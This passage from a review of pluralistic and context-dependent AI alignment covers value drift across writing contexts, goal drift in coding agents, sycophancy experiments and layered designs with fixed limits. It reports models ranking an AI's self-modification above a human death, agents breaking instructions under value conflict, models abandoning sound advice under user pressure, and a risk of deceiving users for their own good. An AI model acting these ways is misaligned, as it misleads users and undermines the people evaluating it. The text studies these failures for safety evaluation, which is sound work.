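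This is good evidence that context affects which values a model expresses, but weaker evidence that the model's priorities change. Historical accuracy comes up in questions about history because it is relevant there, and a model with a fixed ranking of values would show the same pattern. Respect for autonomy also meant something different for a patient than for a learner. Detecting a change in priorities would require conversations in which the same two values conflict in different settings.

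### When variation is a fault

A good adviser would show some of this variation too. For example, a model should sometimes mention healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, but not when discussing tax law.

One way to judge a change in priorities is to ask whether the new context justifies it. In the argumentation framework described earlier, a flood can justify putting life above property because it affects what people need. It is hard to think of a similar reason why a school essay, but not a news article, should treat an AI's self-modification as more important than a human death, or why the relative value of lives in different regions should change between the two. By this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings in the school essay look like a fault, even if the model was only predicting what a teacher would want to read.

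Changes in a model's answers between contexts are easier to judge when the question is factual, because a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a vlog. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about which country has the higher life expectancy differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of contexts, though the errors may be small because some countries have similar figures.

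Writing in a user's voice is a harder case. Someone who asks for a persuasive Reddit post presumably wants it to suit Reddit. But if she also asks the model to choose a charity to support while drafting the post, she probably doesn't want the post's style to affect that choice, and she may not notice if it does. In the route-planning models described earlier, a person can inspect the list of contexts and correct each context's weights. Nobody wrote such a list for a language model, so users have to discover by trial and error which contexts change its priorities.

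### Safety tests in one setting

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a human death in two of the five contexts, but a safety test with only a neutral prompt would have missed this. The neutral prompt isn't a context-free baseline either, because it tended to elicit formal, heavily hedged reasoning and its utility rankings differed more from the rest than those of any other context except Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators either limit their conclusions to the contexts they tested or measure how results vary across contexts.

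An average across contexts can hide a failure. If a model broke a rule in 10% of Reddit tasks and never in the other four contexts, its average failure rate would be 2%. Evaluators would do better to also report the failure rate in the worst context. Since they can't test every task, they can start with those people will use the system for and add some that have produced large shifts before.

A model's priorities can also change as a task gets longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well in single exchanges, but many drifted from their goals under pressure from a long context. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents broke instructions more often when the instructions went against strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than when they supported those values. Accumulated context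 was one of three likely causes. Short tests could miss these changes.

A test in one setting can also raise a false alarm. The disturbing exchange rates between nationalities come from forced choices, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that such preferences affected the quality of a model's work. An evaluator who finds an alarming preference should check whether it appears in the tasks the model will do.

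There is less evidence about newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in these studies, but Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested it on isolated conflicts, not on the same choice in different writing tasks. The most recent models in the June comparison were Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. However, that test covered only one family of models and a narrow set of questions about AI welfare.

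## Alternatives to a single standard, and the case for fixed limits

A system that doesn't apply one standard to everyone still needs a rule for handling disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three such rules in research on pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems to reflect differing human values instead of one averaged target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars.

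| Form | What the model does | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable | Sets out all three positions in one answer | The answer includes every position that people support and no others |
| Steerable pluralism | Follows a stated perspective, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first | The answer is faithful to that perspective |
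| Distributional pluralism | Gives each position as often as people hold it | Over many answers, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% |

The same resident would get quite different answers from the three kinds of model. An Overton model's answer would cover all three positions, perhaps without mentioning that one is much less popular. A distributional model's answer would cover only one, with a one in five chance that it was the case for cars. A steerable model set to put limited mobility first would probably recommend exemptions, however few people wanted them.

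Each form can also fail in a way that a simple test would miss. An Overton answer might describe two of the three real positions and add two that nobody holds, so researchers need to check for invented views as well as missing ones. A steerable model might respond to being told that the user has limited mobility by changing its answer to match a stereotype. Distributional pluralism can hide errors about groups. Suppose 80% of people in the city centre and 20% in the equally populous suburbs want more car-free streets. A model that reversed the two figures would still get the citywide share of 50% right.

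### Answers and irreversible actions

All three forms suit answers better than actions, because a reader can question an answer, ask again or ignore it. Suppose instead that software manages the city's streets, and that a broad expansion means demolishing a car park. An Overton system could describe the options but not choose one. A steerable system could choose once somebody stated a priority, but the city would have to decide whose priority to use.

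A distributional system could choose an option at random, in proportion to the share of people who favour it. This would be reasonable for decisions that are repeated and easy to reverse, such as which Sundays to close a street, but it makes little sense for a demolition. A later draw can't restore the car park, so if the system drew again each year, the car park would have a 97% chance of being gone within five years, even though only half the residents wanted that.

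Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how to act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion should reproduce the actual share of people who hold each view, while a tool for public debate might be designed to give neglected views more space.

### What researchers have tried

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. Only 29 both pursued one of the three forms and specified a real group of people whose judgements the model should reflect. The table has 38 entries because some works appear more than once.

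| Form | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Halpern and colleagues calibrated sets of reward functions to people's disagreements, and their work is one of the table's three distributional entries for a whole population. No work in the table tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable, so those Overton cells are empty. A model could therefore do well on the existing tests and still omit a view that is common in one community but rare elsewhere. These counts cover only the works that met the review's criteria.

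The table also has no dimension for context. It records whose judgements a model should reflect, but not whether the same people would judge differently at work and at home.

### Aligned with whom

If people want different things from a system, it is unclear what it would mean for the system to be aligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) approaches this problem using a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. The agent is the AI system, and the principals include its developers, its users and the people it affects. Misalignment can arise because the system has the wrong objective, because the principals can't tell what it is doing, or because they want different things.

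Predictive policing can involve all three problems. Its stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which partly measure where police have patrolled. Sending more officers to the same areas produces more arrests there, which seem to confirm the software's predictions. Residents of those areas usually can't inspect or correct the software, and it might not do what they want even if it worked as the police wished.

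LaCroix concludes that alignment is "always relative and always partial", and that "the values of humanity" can't be its target. Larger groups of people share fewer specific preferences, and the values they still share, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to guide a system. LaCroix expects this problem to grow as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because its task is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it.

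On this view, institutions have to manage misalignment continuously. Review boards and liability rules can influence a system's objectives, audits and incident reports can show what the system does, and public consultation can give more people a say. LaCroix doubts that a fair procedure would be enough by itself. People might agree on who decides and still end up with a badly specified objective or a system that nobody can check.

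### Preferences that a system should not follow

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, accept that people's values differ but argue that some of those values should not guide AI. They propose that developers train a system to be competent within non-negotiable limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean support for rules that apply predictably to everyone, not obedience to every statute.

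Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys of people's beliefs. UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They think that tolerating bribery can be a rational response to bad institutions, but that an assistant that adapted to it would help keep those institutions bad.

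The limits are constraints, so a system can't break one to be more useful. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It may give a patient bad news gently but not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to keep the patient on it. If no useful answer satisfies all the limits, the system declines the request.

However, these limits don't clearly exclude all of the preferences that motivate them. Suppose a parent asks how to use physical punishment to make a child obey, in a country where this is legal. Accuracy and honesty would require the system to mention the evidence of harm. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine how to measure competence, and this parent's goal is obedience. They say that separate safety rules against lawful but harmful outputs would remain. In such cases, much of the protection would therefore come from those rules,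 which depend on a judgement about harm that is not part of the floor.

### How each argument answers the other

Kazeev and Phan's argument reveals a gap in LaCroix's. An assistant that helps a businessman bribe an official is well aligned with both of them. LaCroix can reply that the public is also affected and should have a say, but if many people tolerate bribery, consulting them may not produce a ban. Kazeev and Phan object similarly to negotiating norms among all stakeholders, because the negotiation could endorse the values that the floor is meant to exclude.

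Kazeev and Phan say that each part of their floor is judged against something other than popular opinion, such as reality for accuracy and outcomes for competence. LaCroix argues that every benchmark reflects a choice about which errors matter and to whom, which makes it harder to treat the floor as neutral. Kazeev and Phan's own compromises involve such choices. They would hold assistants to a higher standard of honesty than the surrounding society, but not to an absolute one, because users would abandon an assistant that lectured them for requesting a sales pitch. They would also have assistants obey laws that require omitting information, such as the European right to be forgotten, and disclose the omission where possible, but laws that require false statements are incompatible with their floor.

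LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is when the objectives are complex enough. This objection is weaker against a list of prohibitions than against a complete set of values, because people can recognise a violation, such as an invented testimonial, without measuring alignment as a whole.

The two positions are compatible in practice. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and their reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Some people would still set limits for others, as LaCroix's account implies, but they would have to do so openly.

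### Who decides what the context is

Above the floor, a system can adapt to a situation only if it can identify it. Kazeev and Phan describe a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable but doesn't say where. The model could infer the jurisdiction from the user's location, language or earlier messages, but someone in Singapore may be asking about a contract under English law. They consider a clarifying question the best solution. That works in a conversation, but a robot moving through a crowded corridor may have no time to ask. Someone then has to define the contexts in advance, which gives them power over everyone else involved, as ranking contexts does in robot planning.

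If naming a context changes a system's priorities, people have a reason to name the wrong one. How much this matters depends on who is harmed. If Ana tells her route planner that a business trip is a holiday, she is the one who arrives late. If a warehouse manager labels a corridor full of workers as empty, he gets faster deliveries but puts the workers at risk. A system could therefore accept a user's description of the context when it affects only that user, but require independent evidence, such as a sensor reading, before it reduces anyone else's protection.

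Fixed limits also reduce what people can gain by lying. A system should not invent a testimonial, for example, whatever people tell it about the context. But people could still lie about the context to influence any priority that remains adjustable. Wu and Bodhwani call for studies of whether users can steer a system predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. Such studies would be more informative if some participants had a reason to lie to the system.

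### Adapting to a user without flattering her

A system that adapts to its user may agree with whatever she says. Researchers call this sycophancy, and training on human feedback encourages it because people often rate agreement above correction. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a sycophantic model can look pluralistic when researchers examine all its answers together. If it agrees with a supporter of car-free streets and then with an opponent, its answers include both views, but neither person hears the other side.

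They tested this with two-turn conversations. The user first asks for guidance and expresses a view, then insists on it or shows displeasure without giving a new reason. In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns that the fund could lose value just when it is needed. The user calls this too cautious, and the model endorses the plan.

The researchers ran 198 such conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o, neither of which is a current model. Three coders from outside the research team judged the answers.

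| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions based on a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply gave in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The remaining revisions mixed the two. Both models did best on disputes that evidence could help settle, and worst on interpersonal and professional matters.

These figures probably overstate how often the models flattered users. Coders had to count a revision as giving in whenever its basis was unclear. The paper describes its rate of principled revision as an upper bound, but this rule would lower the measured rate. The users also never offered a new reason, so a model could make a principled revision only if it supplied the reason itself. In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so some movement towards it may have been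 justified.

The paper also combines its measures into a single score, which averages 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That average is hard to reconcile with the score's definition, under which an answer scores zero unless it acknowledges that its perspective is only partial. Only 11.6% of the second answers did this, so the average can't exceed 0.116 unless the researchers left out many conversations. The separate rates in the table are more useful.

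Judging whether a revision is principled also requires a standard for what counts as a reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that one coder might accept only published research, while another might also accept personal experience or moral intuition. They suggest reporting how the score changes with the standard.

The difference between weights and grounding helps separate adaptation from flattery. If the investor says she cares more about a large gain than about security, the model can give gain more weight. But her insistence is not evidence of how volatile the cryptocurrency is, so the model's estimate of the risk should stay the same. This test is less helpful for a question such as whether to forgive a friend, where there are few facts to rely on.

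Training a system on results instead of approval would not remove the problem. Kazeev and Phan warn that such a system might learn to deceive people for their own good, so they make honesty a constraint. Adapting to people's preferences can also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI. The brief shift in users' priorities after talking to a chatbot is consistent with this.

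### When a culture stands in for a person

A system that knows little about a user may guess her values from her country. Kazeev and Phan's survey figures show why this is both dangerous and a poor form of pluralism. Many people in Lebanon say that bribery is never justifiable, and an assistant that assumed otherwise would misjudge them. Part of the case against following local values is therefore an objection to treating a country's most common view as everyone's view.

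*Re3Culture*, a dataset released in October 2026, offers evidence about what such guesses miss. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. They selected people with a sustained connection to each culture, based on criteria such as nationality, length of residence, language and self-described identity. They also sought variety in age, gender, and region or ethnicity, and kept each person's answers separate instead of creating one profile per country.

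Participants completed general questionnaires about their values and responded to questions about concrete situations, such as family disagreements. They also stated which values mattered most in each situation. Yao and colleagues report three findings that bear on stereotyping:

- Language models came closer to a culture's values when told to answer as its members. However, their answers were less varied than people's and disproportionately reflected certain subgroups.
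- People's general questionnaire answers were only a weak guide to their priorities in concrete situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another.
- People could give similar answers for different reasons, so an answer alone didn't reliably reveal the priorities behind it.

Even an accurate national profile would therefore be a poor substitute for asking a person what matters to her in a particular situation. Priorities within one community were more alike across situations on the same topic, so a system might apply what it learned from one family dispute to another, but it would have less reason to apply that knowledge to a dispute at work.

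The dataset can't show how often culture matters in ordinary requests. The researchers used language models to find questions on which cultures seemed likely to differ, and participants answered only those they rated as culturally important, distinctive and realistic. This is a sensible way to study cultural differences, but a system trained only on such questions might predict differences everywhere. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also testing models on questions where groups give similar answers, to check that they don't predict disagreements that don't exist.

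### A layered design

Kazeev and Phan divide a system's behaviour into three tiers. Language, formality and local conventions adapt freely. Recommendations adapt where people can reasonably disagree, for example about growth and conservation. The limits that make up the floor don't adapt at all. One can combine these fixed limits with context-dependent priorities and a procedure for disputes.

Suppose software controls a traffic barrier on one street. The fixed limit is that ambulances must always be able to get through. The city gives safety a weight of 0.9 and access 0.1 during school hours, then changes these to 0.2 and 0.8 during delivery hours.

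| Barrier setting | Access score | Safety score | Total in school hours | Total in delivery hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Open to permit holders and ambulances | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Closed to everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

If the software used only the weights, it would close the street to everyone during school hours. The limit rules out a full closure, so the software admits only permit holders and ambulances. During delivery hours, the software opens the street to everyone, and the limit has no effect.

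The example also shows two gaps in the proposed floor. None of its four parts requires that ambulances get through, so designers would need further limits for each domain. Kazeev and Phan also treat refusal as an option that always satisfies the constraints, which is plausible for a chatbot but not for a barrier, because a closed barrier that does nothing still blocks an ambulance. Someone therefore has to choose a safe default for any system that acts in the world.

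People may dispute any part of this design. A shopkeeper might complain that the school-hours setting applies during the holidays, which the city can fix with a better calendar. A parent might want safety to count for more during delivery hours, which is a decision about priorities. A resident who uses a wheelchair might argue that her access should be a fixed limit instead of one consideration among several. The software company shouldn't settle the last two disputes alone, since it has its own interests and doesn't represent the people who use the street. The city can hear complaints about a barrier setting after changing it, but it has to hear objections to demolishing a car park before the work begins.

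### What exists and what is only proposed

Parts of this design exist. Kazeev and Phan argue that developers of leading AI systems already train them to be accurate and honest even when users would reward something else. Researchers have also built small versions of Wyner and colleagues' minimum levels and Rustagi and colleagues' contextual planner. For disputes, LaCroix points to the Habermas Machine, an AI system meant to approximate democratic deliberation by bringing out competing views and letting people revise them.

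Other parts are still proposals, including Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method for learning each person's weights in each context. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train for the floor first, adapt only within it, and then check that each local version still meets it. They also propose the public process for challenging the floor.

Tzeng and Dignum propose that software agents negotiate when the people they represent have conflicting values. In their urban planning example, the groups involved explain what they need, comment on a draft plan and negotiate changes. The planner then revises the draft. Tzeng and Dignum want AI systems to model this process.
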